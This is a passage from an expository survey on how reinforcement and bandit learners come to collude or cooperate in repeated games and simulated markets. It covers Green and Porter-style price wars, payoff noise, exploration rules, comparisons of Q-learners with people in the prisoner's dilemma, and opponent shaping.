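Green and Porter assumed that firms would need an explicit agreement to follow their scheme, because it is complicated and requires close coordination. *Algorithmic collusion with imperfect monitoring* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2021) found that Q-learners can learn a similar scheme without agreeing or communicating.

Two learners repeatedly chose how much to sell, from 70 to 105 units in steps of 2.5. The price was their total sales subtracted from either 290 or 310, with equal probability. Competing firms would sell 100 units each and earn 10,000 each on average, while perfectly colluding firms would sell 75 each and earn 11,250. The learners had a δ of 0.95, and their only input was the previous price. A price of 140 could mean that both had sold 75 units when demand was weak, or that one had sold 75 and the other 95 when demand was strong.

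Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each setting, with the same stopping rule as Ye. The learners did not collude fully, but they earned well above the competitive profit. Low prices, whether caused by a defection or by weak demand, set off price wars that were harsh at first and faded over several periods. As the theory predicts, profits were lower when the rival's sales were harder to infer from the price.

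A learner that remembers only one price cannot count the rounds of a punishment. It has to infer from that price how far the price war has progressed, so a punishment can last several periods only if the learners respond to each low price with sales that lead to the price marking the next stage.

Defections were easier to detect in the experiment than in Green and Porter's model. Demand had only two levels, so if both learners were supposed to sell 75 units, only prices of 140 and 160 could occur without a defection. Selling too much produced some other price at least half the time. The learners' price wars after weak demand resemble those in Green and Porter's model, but perfectly rational firms could have avoided them by punishing only prices other than 140 and 160.

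Learning was also slow, taking hundreds of thousands of periods. Calvano and colleagues reply that collusion starts well before the strategies settle and that firms can train their algorithms before using them. In currency markets, where a period may last a fraction of a second, even millions of periods could fit into a few weeks.

A more basic objection is that some apparent collusion comes from how Q-learners update. They revise only the value of the action they just took, so their estimates for other actions can stay wrong for a long time. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes argued that this explains high prices among simple learners. In *Algorithmic collusion, genuine and spurious*, Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues (2021) replied that those learners did not explore at random, and that learners which do explore at random learn genuinely collusive strategies. The price wars support this reply for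 learners that can respond to past prices, because estimation errors alone would not explain why they punish a defection and then recover.

Later work shows that the effect of hiding information from learners depends on which information is hidden. Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Information Disclosure in Algorithmic Pricing*, simulated sellers that could see each other's prices but not necessarily the state of demand. In theory, hiding demand should raise impatient sellers' profits, because they can no longer time their undercutting for a boom, and lower patient sellers' profits, because they can no longer match their prices to demand. Among the Q-learners, hiding demand instead lowered profits when δ was low and raised them when δ was high. The pattern was the same under a second model of demand.

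Wang and Ye conclude that restricting information may backfire on regulators, whereas *Too Noisy to Collude?* (Zhang, 2025) presents control over information as a practical way to weaken collusion. Wang and Ye's results are compatible with those of Calvano and colleagues, because Wang and Ye hid demand, while Calvano and colleagues made it harder to infer a rival's actions. A policy of restricting information could do either.

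### Trading agents and two routes to collusion

Noise in a financial market can change how agents come to collude as well as how much they earn from colluding. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates speculators that know something about an asset's true value and use Q-learning to decide how much to trade. Yang (2025), in a discussion of the paper with the same title, describes the setting as a repeated version of Kyle's 1985 model, in which informed traders hide among people who trade for unrelated reasons. The more a speculator buys on good news, the more it pushes up the price and the less profit it leaves for the others, so speculators cooperate by trading cautiously.

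The speculators earned more than they would have under competition, without agreement, communication or intent. Dou and colleagues identify two mechanisms. In one, the speculators learn price-trigger strategies like those in Green and Porter's model. This happens when there is little noise and many of the other investors do not react to information. An unusual price is then a fairly reliable sign of aggressive trading, and the threat of retaliation keeps the speculators cautious.

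Under other conditions, a learning error that Dou and colleagues call over-pruning dominates. Suppose a speculator tries a large order and loses money because of random trades by others. It lowers its estimate of what large orders earn and stops placing them, so it never finds out that the loss was bad luck. The effect of a lucky result doesn't last, because the speculator repeats the order and corrects its estimate. Large orders are also more exposed to bad luck because they magnify price swings. If all the speculators give up large orders, they all earn more, although none is deterring the others.

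In slides for a European Central Bank forum, Goldstein (2026) labels the mechanisms "artificial intelligence" and "artificial stupidity". In both cases the market becomes less liquid and prices reflect less information. The slides also describe follow-up work in which more advanced agents plan ahead together, create price bubbles and then coordinate their selling.

Noise weakens threats of retaliation, but in these simulations the speculators kept colluding by the other route. An overseer who added noise to a market might therefore stop the retaliation without restoring competition, whereas Green and Porter's theory implies that enough noise makes collusion impossible.

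Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to calling this collusion because the word implies a secret agreement and, according to the Wharton paper, there was none. This is a strong objection to treating over-pruning as wrongdoing by the agents, but a weaker one to the finding itself, because other traders face a worse market whatever the cause.

Cooperation without threats can also arise in the prisoner's dilemma. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (Conjeaud, 2026) studies Q-learners that have no memory of past rounds and learn only from their own payoffs. Two players each choose how often their learner experiments, then let the learners play. Conjeaud proves that whenever these choices are in equilibrium, both players earn more than they would from constant defection. In simulations, the learners alternated between periods of mutual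 cooperation and mutual defection. Each player's incentive to make its own learner experiment more weakens cooperation but does not eliminate it. A learner that experiments more discovers sooner that defecting pays and can exploit the slower one.

Conjeaud's result depends on learners continuing to experiment at a constant rate. Theoretical work by Dolgopolov and by Xu and Zhao, which Conjeaud cites, finds that only defection is stable in the long run when learners follow the usual rule of experimenting at random and their experimentation fades away.

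## Predicting what agents learn from their own noisy rewards

Calculations for repeated games use average payoffs, so payoff noise doesn't affect the results. But an agent that learns from experience sees one reward at a time, and a run of good or bad luck can change what it learns, even when it can see everything its partner does.

### People paid in lottery tickets

In the cleanest test, which used people instead of programs, Bereby-Meyer and Roth paid one group fixed sums and another group lottery tickets with the same expected value. The payoffs were 10.5 cents each for mutual cooperation and 7.5 cents each for mutual defection. If only one player defected, the defector's payoff was 17.5 cents and the cooperator's was 0.5 cents.

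A third group received the fixed sums and also watched lotteries that had no effect on its pay. The experimenters added this control because the lottery players knew who had just won, and reacting to that information alone might have changed their choices.

In the repeated version, 198 people played 20 games of ten rounds, with a new partner for each game. The table shows how many cooperated:

| Payment | First round, first game | First round, last game | Tenth round, first game | Tenth round, last game |
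|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 61% | 93% | 22% | 7% |
| Fixed, with irrelevant lotteries | 61% | 92% | 26% | 4% |
| Lottery | 40% | 48% | 40% | 10% |

With fixed payoffs, people learned to cooperate early in a game and defect near its end. In the simplest theory, they should never have cooperated, because they knew that each game had ten rounds. Lottery players also learned to defect at the end, but they hardly learned to cooperate at the start. Their cooperation at the start rose from 40% to 48%, which was not statistically significant. The irrelevant lotteries made almost no difference, so the extra information does not explain the result.

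The lottery players already cooperated less in the first round, before they had any rewards to learn from. This may be chance, since there were only three lottery sessions. Bereby-Meyer and Roth note that the contrast remains if one compares only sessions in which half the players cooperated at the start.

With changing partners, noise had the opposite effect. Here 172 people played 200 single rounds, each with a new partner. Cooperation fell to about 10% within 20 rounds when payoffs were fixed, but took about 180 rounds to fall that far when they were lotteries.

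Bereby-Meyer and Roth explain both results by partial reinforcement, which means rewarding an action only some of the time. Experiments on individual learning had long shown that this slows learning. When people get a new partner every round, they have to learn that defecting earns more, so slow learners cooperate for longer. When they keep the same partner for ten rounds, they have to learn that cooperation brings cooperation in return, and slow learners miss out on it. This learning is delayed further because a player who tries cooperating keeps meeting partners who have not yet learned to reciprocate.

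Risk aversion would not produce this pattern, because if people disliked the lottery that came with cooperating, noise should have reduced cooperation in both versions. Bereby-Meyer and Roth also considered whether players resented unequal results. After mutual cooperation, players cooperated again 81% of the time if both had won and 79% if only the partner had won. These rates show no sign of resentment, but the evidence is weak because both players win in only about 1% of such rounds.

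Lottery tickets carry little information about differences this small. Mutual cooperation wins a dollar 10.5% of the time and mutual defection 7.5%. To separate those rates by two standard errors, a player would need about 700 rounds of each outcome, but the experiment lasted only 200 rounds. Defecting raises the chance of winning by seven percentage points whatever the partner does, which a player could detect with roughly 60 to 200 rounds of each action. Players could read these probabilities off the payoff table, so they did not need to estimate them.

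The lottery tickets still influenced players' choices. After mutual cooperation, lottery players cooperated again 83% of the time if they won and 68% if they lost. Control players did so 87% of the time after a meaningless win and 85% after a meaningless loss. Most tickets lose, so if partners choose independently, a cooperating pair has about a 48% chance of cooperating again in the next round with lotteries, compared with 73% in the control group. At these rates, few pairs would keep cooperating for ten rounds.

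### Learners that do not know they have a partner

The people in this experiment knew the payoffs and saw their partner's choices. A bandit learner may have neither kind of information. Many pricing programs seem to be in this position. *Algorithmic Collusion* (Hansen, Misra and Pai, 2021) cites an estimate that only 2.4% of sellers on Amazon's marketplace ran pricing algorithms that took rivals' prices into account.

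If a partner cooperates with a fixed probability regardless of the learner's action, defecting earns more on average, so a bandit learner should end up defecting. But if two learners tend to cooperate in the same rounds and defect in the same rounds, cooperating mostly earns 3 and defecting mostly earns 1, so cooperating looks better in each learner's records.

*The Illusion of Collusion* (Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan, 2026) calls this matching of choices "synchronicity" and measures it separately for each action. H stands for cooperating, as in setting a high price, and L stands for defecting. ξ_H is the share of the rounds in which a learner cooperated that its partner cooperated too, and ξ_L is the equivalent share for defection.

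They scale the payoffs so that defecting on a cooperator pays 1 and being defected on pays 0. Mutual cooperation pays β and mutual defection γ. The learner's average rewards are then

cooperating: βξ_H

defecting: (1 − ξ_L) × 1 + ξ_L × γ = 1 − (1 − γ)ξ_L.

Cooperating has the higher average if

βξ_H + (1 − γ)ξ_L > 1.

Dividing the running example's payoffs by 5 gives a β of 0.6 and a γ of 0.2, so the condition becomes 0.6ξ_H + 0.8ξ_L > 1. Even if the partner always matches the learner's cooperation, the condition holds only if more than half of the learner's defections also met a defection. Otherwise, the learner's records contain too many payoffs of 5.

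Douglas and colleagues give two histories of 12 rounds, with β at 0.5 and γ at 0.25:

| | History A | History B |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 10 | 5 |
| Only the first learner cooperated | 1 | 1 |
| Only the second learner cooperated | 1 | 1 |
| Both defected | 0 | 5 |
| ξ_H | 10/11 | 5/6 |
| ξ_L | 0 | 5/6 |
| βξ_H + (1 − γ)ξ_L | 0.45 | 1.04 |
| Average from cooperating | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Average from defecting | 1.00 | 0.38 |

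The two learners made the same choice as each other in ten rounds of each history. In history A, each learner defected only once, when its partner happened to cooperate, so the value of defecting in its records is 1. In history B, five rounds of mutual defection have lowered that value to 0.38. The pair in history A is therefore about to start defecting, even though it has cooperated more than the pair in history B, which is about to settle on cooperation.

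Douglas and colleagues also prove that if the two learners' choices are not positively correlated, defecting earns a higher average reward than cooperating in every prisoner's dilemma. Any cooperation between them therefore depends on something that makes them act alike, and the main candidate is how they explore.

### How the learners explore

Every bandit learner must occasionally try the action that currently looks worse, because its reward estimates may be wrong. The simplest method, epsilon-greedy, picks an action at random in a fixed share of rounds and otherwise takes the action with the higher average reward.

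Suppose two such learners explore in 10% of rounds and both prefer to cooperate. Half of the random choices are also cooperation, so each cooperates 95% of the time. In the running example, cooperating then earns 3 × 0.95 = 2.85 on average, while a random defection earns 5 × 0.95 + 0.05 = 4.8. Sooner or later, one of them switches to defecting. Once both prefer to defect, cooperating earns 0.15 and defecting earns 1.2, so neither switches back. Douglas and colleagues prove that epsilon-greedy learners with a constant exploration rate always end up preferring to defect.

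The proof extends to other learners that never stop choosing at random, provided that each learner's probability of cooperating settles to a fixed value. Otherwise, the result can fail. Douglas and colleagues describe two learners that each cooperate with a probability of 99% in even rounds and 51% in odd ones. Because these probabilities rise and fall together, cooperating looks better than defecting for some payoffs, though not for those of the running example.

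A firm has little reason to choose constant exploration. If it believes it faces a fixed market, random choices keep costing it money long after it has found the best price. It would do better with a rule that explores less over time, and the outcome under such rules is uncertain.

One such rule explores at random for a set number of rounds and then commits to the action with the higher average reward. If exploration lasts a single round, two learners have a one-in-four chance of settling on cooperation, whatever the payoffs, because that is the chance that both try cooperating first. Longer exploration makes it less likely that their actions will be correlated by luck, and the chance of cooperation falls exponentially. In the running example, a rough normal approximation puts that chance near one in a thousand after 50 rounds.

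When exploration fades gradually instead, two learners begin by choosing almost at random, find that defecting pays more, and increasingly defect together. This lowers their average payoff for defecting towards the payoff for mutual defection. Meanwhile, they rarely cooperate, so their average for cooperating still mostly reflects the early rounds. Over those rounds, the partner's chance of cooperating fell from a half towards zero, and Douglas and colleagues calculate that the partner cooperated about a quarter of the times the learner did.

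The average for cooperating therefore settles near a quarter of the payoff for mutual cooperation. In the running example, that average is 0.75 and mutual defection gives 1, so the learners will probably keep defecting. If the payoff from mutual defection were only 0.5, they would probably switch to cooperating. In simulations of 10,000 rounds, the boundary between defection and cooperation was close to the predicted one, although with faster fading the same payoffs could lead to either outcome.

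Vigorous competition in the early rounds later makes cooperating look better to such a pair of agents, so an overseer could easily be wrong to find that competition reassuring.

Some learners choose actions without any randomness. An upper-confidence-bound (UCB) rule adds a bonus to each action's average reward and picks the action with the higher total. The bonus shrinks as the learner tries the action more often, so the learner keeps returning to actions it knows little about. Two identical UCB learners with identical records always make the same choice, so cooperating always earns 3 and defecting always earns 1. Neither learner discovers that defecting against a cooperator earns 5, because whenever one defects, the other does too.

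Douglas and colleagues prove that any two identical deterministic bandit learners that try both actions will come to rank cooperating above defecting. A coin toss on the first move does not prevent this in UCB learners. If one cooperates and the other defects, each then tries the action it has not yet taken, so after two rounds both have earned 0 from cooperating and 5 from defecting. Because their records match, they act alike from then on. If the exploration bonus is large enough, they eventually return to cooperating and learn that it earns more than defecting.

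Larger differences between the learners make the result unpredictable. When Douglas and colleagues gave two UCB learners different exploration settings, 41% of about 73,000 simulated games ended in cooperation. When the settings matched but one learner started up to 99 rounds before the other, 38% of games ended in cooperation. These games used randomly drawn payoffs, and small changes in payoffs or settings often reversed the outcome.

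### What noisy rewards do to this

Payoff noise makes the two learners' records differ. Both may cooperate, but if one has a lucky round and the other an unlucky one, their next choices may differ. If one then defects while the other cooperates, the defector receives the payoff of 5, which it would not have received if their records had stayed identical.

Hansen and colleagues had already shown how much this matters by simulating two sellers who chose among 91 prices from 0.10 to 1.00. Each seller used a version of UCB and saw only its own profit. Each seller's expected profit per period was 0.144 if both charged the competitive price of 0.40, and 0.192 if both charged the monopoly price of 0.80. The researchers added random errors to the observed profit, from at most 0.1 in either direction in the least noisy markets to at most 10 in the noisiest.

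After two million periods, sellers in the noisiest markets charged about 0.40. Prices rose as the noise fell, and in the clearest markets they were statistically indistinguishable from the monopoly price. The share of simulations in which the two sellers ended within a cent of each other also rose, from 3% to 69%. When a seller in a clear market tries a higher price, its rival tends to be trying one too, so the seller loses fewer customers than if it had raised its price alone.

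Two further simulations support this explanation. Epsilon-greedy sellers, whose random experiments are independent, charged about the competitive price at every noise level. When one seller used UCB and the other instantly copied its price, they reached the monopoly price at every noise level. Noise therefore lowers prices by breaking the correlation between them, and doesn't lower them when something else keeps them correlated.

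Douglas and colleagues found a similar pattern in a different market model with 100 possible prices. UCB sellers learned to charge the highest available price when there was no noise. With noise, their prices scattered and were generally lower than those of sellers that explored first and then committed.

The effect of noise also depends on whether it is independent across learners. If a shock changed both rewards by the same amount, two identical deterministic learners would still have identical records and would keep choosing the same actions. A shared shock, such as a busy week for the whole market, may therefore make their behavior diverge much less than independent errors would.

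*Learned Collusion* (Compte, 2023) finds a related difference among Q-learners with no memory of past rounds, which have more trouble escaping from defection when separate shocks hit each learner's payoffs. To escape, both learners must try cooperating at about the same time. Compte also finds that noise makes cooperation less durable. Like the learners in Conjeaud's simulations, these learners never stop exploring and alternate between phases of defection and phases in which mutual cooperation comes and goes. Their behaviour need not settle down as the bandit proof requires, because recent rewards keep moving their estimates.

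Owners may be able to undo this effect. Compte lets each owner add a fixed bonus for one action to its learner's estimates and choose the size that earns the owner the most. A bonus for cooperating sometimes costs money, but it also makes long phases of defection rarer and shorter. When both owners choose in their own interest, Compte finds equilibria with about as much cooperation under noisy payoffs as under fixed ones, even when the shocks are private. Owners can't make the bonus too large, because a partner can exploit a learner that always cooperates. An overseer who relied on noise to keep sellers competing would still have to watch for such adjustments, which Compte warns may be hard for an outsider to detect.

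Noise can also push learners towards collusion. The simulated traders that gave up large orders after unlucky losses ended up colluding as a result. Whether noise promotes or hinders collusion depends on which action learners abandon after a streak of bad luck.

### Learners that score both actions

A well-known result about another kind of learner, the exponential-weights learner, seems to contradict much of this. Such a learner keeps a running total of what each action would have earned. It multiplies each total by a learning rate and chooses each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of the result. *On the Robustness of Learning in Games with Stochastically Perturbed Payoff Observations* (Bravo and Mertikopoulos, 2014) proves that these learners eventually stop playing dominated actions, however noisy their observations are. An action is dominated if another one does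 better whatever the other players do, as cooperating is in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma.

The proof compares how fast the gap between the two totals grows with how fast the noise in it grows. In the running example, defecting earns 2 more than cooperating against a cooperator and 1 more against a defector, so the expected gap grows by at least 1 per round. The noise grows only with the square root of the number of rounds. If each observation has an independent error with a standard deviation of 10, then after 100 rounds the expected gap is at least 100 and the noise in it has a standard deviation of about 141, so cooperating could easily have the higher observed total. After 10,000 rounds, the expected gap is at least 10,000 and the standard deviation is about 1,414.

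By at least one measure, noise does not lengthen the average time it takes to learn to defect. In the continuous-time model that Bravo and Mertikopoulos use, if a learner starts with a 50% probability of cooperating and has a constant learning rate of 0.1, that probability first falls to 1% after an average of at most 46 units of time, at any noise level. But the people with lottery tickets took far longer to learn to defect than those with fixed payoffs.

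The crucial assumption is that the learner receives a noisy score for both actions at every moment, including the one it did not take. It can therefore compare cooperating and defecting against the same behaviour by its partner. A bandit learner sees only the score for the action it took, so it has to compare rounds in which it cooperated with rounds in which it defected, and its partner may have behaved differently in the two sets. Averaging over more rounds reduces the noise in that comparison but does not remove the correlation between the learner's actions and its partner's. Two UCB learners can therefore settle on cooperation even when their rewards are perfectly accurate, while exponential-weights learners that receive scores for both actions end up defecting even when those scores are very inaccurate.

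An agent has the extra information only if it can observe it or work it out. A trader that sees every bid in an auction can work out what another bid would have earned, but a seller that sees only its own sales needs a model of its rival to work out what another price would have earned.

The theorem has two other limits. First, it covers errors in observing payoffs, but Bravo and Mertikopoulos leave aside payoffs that are themselves random. In related evolutionary models, where random shocks change how fast each type of player multiplies, dominated strategies die out only if the shocks are not too variable. Second, the theorem assumes that each action's payoff depends only on what the partner is doing now. If defecting today makes the partner defect tomorrow, it may lower an agent's total payoff, so the result does not rule out cooperation between learners that condition on each other's past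 actions.

The theorem does not imply that the learners do well either. Bravo and Mertikopoulos also show that, if the learning rate falls over time, a learner has no regret in the long run, meaning that no single fixed action would have earned more on average against what its partner actually did. Two learners that always defect have no regret, yet each earns 1 instead of the 3 it would earn if both cooperated.

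### Which learners end up cooperating

The table gives the usual outcome for each learner when it meets another of the same kind:

| Learner | Rewards | Usual outcome | What sustains any cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the same partner | Fixed | Cooperation until near the end | Reciprocity |
| People with the same partner | Noisy | Some cooperation, with little improvement | Weaker reciprocity |
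| People with changing partners | Noisy | Defection, reached slowly | Slow learning |
| Bandit learners with constant exploration | Fixed or noisy | Defection | Nothing |
| Bandit learners with fading exploration | Fixed | Either, depending on payoffs and early luck | Correlated choices |
| Identical UCB learners | Fixed | Cooperation | Correlated choices |
| Identical UCB learners | Separate noise for each | Closer to competition as noise grows | Correlated choices, while they last |
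| Q-learners with no memory and constant exploration | Noisy | Spells of cooperation, or more if owners add a bias | Correlated choices and the bias |
| Exponential-weights learners that score both actions | Noisy observations | Defection | Nothing |

People in the control group, who had fixed payoffs, cooperated in the ordinary sense. After cooperating, they cooperated again about 85% of the time if their partner had also cooperated, but at most 21% of the time if the partner had defected. A player who defected could therefore expect to lose the partner's cooperation.

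Two identical UCB learners also end up with 3 each instead of 1. This is cooperation only in its result, because each learner chooses the action with the better record, and those records misstate the payoff from defecting against a cooperator. Douglas and colleagues call the outcome "naive collusion" and say they do not mean to imply anticompetitive conduct, though if the learners are sellers, their customers still pay the high price.

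A designer who wants agents to help each other should not rely on this kind of cooperation, because it offers almost no protection against a partner that changes its behaviour. Suppose a bandit learner has cooperated for 1,000 rounds, earning 3 in each, and has recorded an average of 1 for defecting. If its partner then starts to defect every time, the learner's average for cooperating stays above 1 for another 2,000 rounds, ignoring exploration. The learner keeps cooperating and the partner collects 5 in each of those rounds, whereas tit for tat would have responded after one round.

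## Training agents that respond to each other

A Q-learner that remembers the last round's moves has all the information tit for tat uses, and it can learn from its rewards alone that defecting brings retaliation.

### One update, with and without luck

Suppose a Q-learner plays the running example with a δ of 0.9 and a learning rate, α, of 0.15. Its partner plays a one-round version of grim trigger, cooperating only if both agents cooperated in the last round. The pair occasionally restarts from mutual cooperation, so the learner gets more than one try.

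Partway through training, the learner's estimates for the situation "both cooperated" are 20 for cooperating and 21 for defecting. It therefore defects and earns 5, but in the next situation its partner defects. If the learner already knows that the best it can do there is to defect for ever, which is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, the update is

new value of defecting = 0.85 × 21 + 0.15 × (5 + 0.9 × 10) = 19.95.

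The learner has just received the largest payoff in the game, yet its estimate has fallen, because the update also counts what comes next. Cooperating now has the higher value. The next time both agents have cooperated, the learner cooperates again and the update is

new value of cooperating = 0.85 × 20 + 0.15 × (3 + 0.9 × 20) = 20.15.

With enough practice, the two values approach the totals of 30 for cooperating with a grim-trigger player and 14 for defecting against one. The learner comes to punish defection in the same way, because defecting earns more than cooperating against a partner that is defecting.

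Now let mutual cooperation pay 30 with a probability of 10% and nothing otherwise, which keeps the average at 3. If the learner cooperates and is unlucky, the update becomes

new value of cooperating = 0.85 × 20 + 0.15 × (0 + 0.9 × 20) = 19.70.

This is below 19.95, so one unlucky reward makes the learner defect next time. The learner has a record that its partner cooperated, but the update rule doesn't use this to discount the bad result.

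A fully trained learner is better protected. Its estimate for cooperating is 30, and each loss lowers the estimate by 1.5%, so it takes 51 losses in a row to bring it below 14. But a run that long takes about 2,100 rounds on average to appear, and training lasts much longer. With α at 0.05, the learner would need 153 losses in a row, which is extremely unlikely. However, a recent comparison of Q-learners with people found that a low learning rate can hurt cooperation even when rewards are fixed.

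### Q-learners compared with people

Much of this research goes back to a 2020 study by Calvano and co-authors, in which Q-learners set prices for competing products. The learners often settled on collusive prices. After one cut its price, average prices fell and then gradually rose again, so the learners seemed to have learned both to punish price cuts and to reward cooperation. However, their strategies were hard to describe because each learner could choose among many prices.

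*Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) used the prisoner's dilemma instead, where a learner that remembers one round has only 16 possible strategies. The payoff was 50 for defecting on a cooperator, 25 for mutual defection and 12 for cooperating with a defector. The researchers ran twelve treatments, combining three payoffs for mutual cooperation (32, 40 and 48) with four values of δ. In each treatment, they trained 1,000 pairs of Q-learners until neither learner's strategy had changed for 100 million rounds or the pair had played a billion rounds. They then measured cooperation over another 1,000 rounds.

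For the human side, they recruited 240 people for four of the treatments and used earlier experiments for the rest. People cooperated more in all twelve. The table shows the difference in percentage points:

| δ | Cooperation pays 32 | Cooperation pays 40 | Cooperation pays 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 8 | 21 | 42 |
| 0.75 | 19 | 59 | 37 |
| 0.90 | 27 | 41 (not significant) | 23 (not significant) |
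| 0.95 | 14 (not significant) | 27 (not significant) | 28 |

Grim trigger can sustain cooperation if δ is at least 0.72, 0.40 and 0.08 for the three payoffs respectively. Yet the learners almost never cooperated at a δ of 0.5, even when the payoff from mutual cooperation was 48. At a δ of 0.75 and a payoff of 40, they cooperated in 0.35% of rounds, while people cooperated in about 60%. Like Ye's pricing algorithms, the Q-learners cooperated far less readily than the theoretical threshold implies. The comparison with people favours the learners, because the human figures include the rounds in which people were still learning.

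With a learning rate of 0.05, about 70% of learners learned to always defect, even in the four treatments most favourable to cooperation. At higher rates, about 20% did. A designer who tries to protect cooperation by lowering the learning rate to average out noisy rewards may therefore make cooperation less likely.

The researchers also increased exploration until random choices alone would test each entry in a learner's table about 1,000 times instead of 20. The learners then cooperated slightly more than people did when δ was 0.95 and the payoff from cooperation was 40 or 48. In treatments less favourable to cooperation, extra exploration often reduced it. For example, cooperation fell from about 40% to 20% when δ was 0.9 and the payoff was 40.

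People and learners also cooperated in different ways. When δ was at least 0.9 and the payoff for mutual cooperation was at least 40, tit for tat and grim trigger accounted for 83% to 95% of people's estimated strategies. The learners often used win-stay lose-shift, which people hardly used, or a rule that Kasberger and colleagues call win-shift lose-shift. A learner following this last rule cooperates only if both players defected in the last round, so two such learners alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

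A player can easily exploit this rule. In the running example, each player alternates between earning 3 and 1. A player that defects when it should cooperate earns 5 instead of 3, and both then defect in the next round, as they would have anyway. The learners miss this opportunity because of the order in which they learn. They start by defecting, and eventually both may try cooperating after a round of mutual defection and find that they earn more. By then they seldom visit the situation that follows a successful defection, so its estimated value still reflects the earlier period of constant defection. When exploration stops, that outdated estimate becomes permanent. Keeping exploration at 5% or more made the rule less common but did not eliminate it.

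Training partners also affect which strategy an agent learns. In the main experiment by Kasberger and colleagues, each learner trained with one partner throughout. When the researchers rotated partners within larger groups, win-shift lose-shift disappeared and grim trigger became the main cooperative strategy. People still cooperated more than the learners did. Anyone testing a trained agent would therefore want to know which partners it trained with, since the same algorithm can learn a forgiving or an unforgiving strategy.

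### Which outcomes last

Longer memory had little effect on how often these Q-learners cooperated. Averaged across all settings, remembering two rounds instead of one raised cooperation by 1.2 percentage points, and remembering three raised it by 0.2. More memory allows better strategies, but it also gives the learner more to learn, since a table for one round has 8 entries and a table for three has 128.

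*How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* proves a stronger result for agents that learn differently. Each agent has a belief about the other agents' strategies and plays close to its best response for a long stretch of rounds. It then tests the belief against what it observed and, if the belief fails, draws a new one at random. If the belief passes, the agent usually keeps it, but still draws a new one with probability ξ^f(V), where ξ is a small number and f(V) rises with V, the total payoff the agent expects. An agent that expects a high payoff therefore rarely replaces a belief that passes.

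As a rough illustration, let f(V) equal the average payoff per round in the running example and let ξ be 0.1. Under mutual defection, each agent has a 0.1 probability of abandoning a belief that has passed the test. Under mutual cooperation, that probability is 0.1³, or 0.001. If ξ is 0.01, the two probabilities differ by a factor of 10,000. As ξ shrinks, the agents spend almost all their time in the outcomes that are hardest to leave. If all agents use the same f, the agent with the lowest payoff is the most likely to abandon its belief, so the outcomes that last are the approximate equilibria in which the worst-off agent does best.

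The paper applies this to firms that repeatedly choose how much to sell and see a slightly noisy public record of each firm's sales. Longer memory cannot lower the worst-off firm's expected profit in the lasting outcomes, because a firm that remembers four periods can ignore the oldest and play as if it remembered three. The result holds for actual profits to within a small error, but it does not guarantee that longer memory raises profits.

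Patience and accurate monitoring make punishment effective. In the proof, as in Green and Porter's model, the firms respond to a bad sign by competing for a fixed number of periods. In the running example, two periods of competition are enough to deter patient agents. When monitoring noise is small, the record nearly always shows every firm's exact sales, so few punishments start by accident. The record is much better evidence than the single market price in Green and Porter's model.

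By the main theorem, if memory is long enough, δ is high enough and monitoring noise is low enough, "learning parameters can be chosen" so that every lasting outcome is collusive. Even the lowest profit is then higher than the lowest profit under competition. Identical firms' profits can come arbitrarily close to the most they could earn by all selling the same amount, which is often the monopoly profit.

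The parameters are the randomness in an agent's responses, the tolerance of its test and the fineness of its beliefs. The proof sets them after the payoffs, memory, patience and noise are known. For example, responses must be precise enough for an agent to act on the smallest loss that any deviation would cause. The theorem therefore shows that suitable settings exist for each such game, but not that firms' actual algorithms use them or that firms would want to use them. According to the paper, an agent that experiments more readily at a given payoff can steer the group towards outcomes that favour it, so an owner might gain by departing from the shared rule.

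The theorem also describes a limit in which experiments become extremely rare, and it does not give a time by which collusion will appear. The agents must know the payoffs and test their beliefs on a common schedule, with restarts. Because they calculate their best responses from known payoffs, payoff noise does not affect these calculations. The paper's claim that collusion is "inevitable" applies to learners designed and tuned in this way, not to pricing software in general.

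### How much exploration helps

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games*, studied a setting where defection worsens the environment for both agents. In a stochastic game, the agents' actions can change the conditions they face in the next round. In this game, a pair begins in a prosperous state, where cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 5. Any defection moves both to a degraded state in which they earn nothing, and they have a 5% chance of recovering in each round. For the software agents, this might be a customer who leaves after a bad release and is slow to return.

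The learners are of a type called actor–critic. One part estimates the value of each action and another gradually shifts the agent's probabilities towards actions with higher values. Exploration enters as a bonus for keeping those probabilities mixed, with a strength of η. If z is the natural logarithm of the odds that an agent cooperates, the learning rule amounts to

change in z = (value of cooperating − value of defecting) − ηz.

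The last term pulls every preference back towards even odds, so an agent keeps a strong preference only while the values still support it. The pair stops changing when z equals the difference in values divided by η.

When δ is 0.9 and both agents nearly always defect, defecting is worth only about 1 more than cooperating. Cooperating is worth almost 24 more than defecting when both nearly always cooperate, because a defection would make them lose the prosperous state. Moderate exploration can overcome the weak preference for defecting while leaving the strong preference for cooperating in place.

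Geng and colleagues found that pairs with an η of 0.5 ended up cooperating from only about half the possible starting points. At an η of 1.5, they ended up cooperating from all of them. At 3 and 5.5, exploration also began to undermine cooperation. The equilibrium condition implies that agents with an η of 5.5 cooperate only about half the time.

These results come from equations in which agents estimate values accurately before their behaviour changes much, so random variation in the rewards averages out. They also depend on an environment that penalises defection. Bandit learners that explore at a constant rate end up defecting because they face no such penalty, and extra exploration helped Kasberger and colleagues' Q-learners cooperate only when cooperation was already attractive.

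### Training agents to influence their partners

All these learners treat their partner as part of the surroundings. In opponent shaping, an agent also takes into account how its behaviour will change what the partner learns. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the settings that determine the two agents' behaviour, and let V₁ be the first agent's expected total reward. An ordinary learner tries to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂). In 2018, Foerster and colleagues introduced Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), which instead tries to increase

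V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂),

where Δθ₂ is the change that the partner's next learning step will make. That step depends on θ₁, so the first agent can benefit from retaliating now if this makes the partner learn to cooperate.

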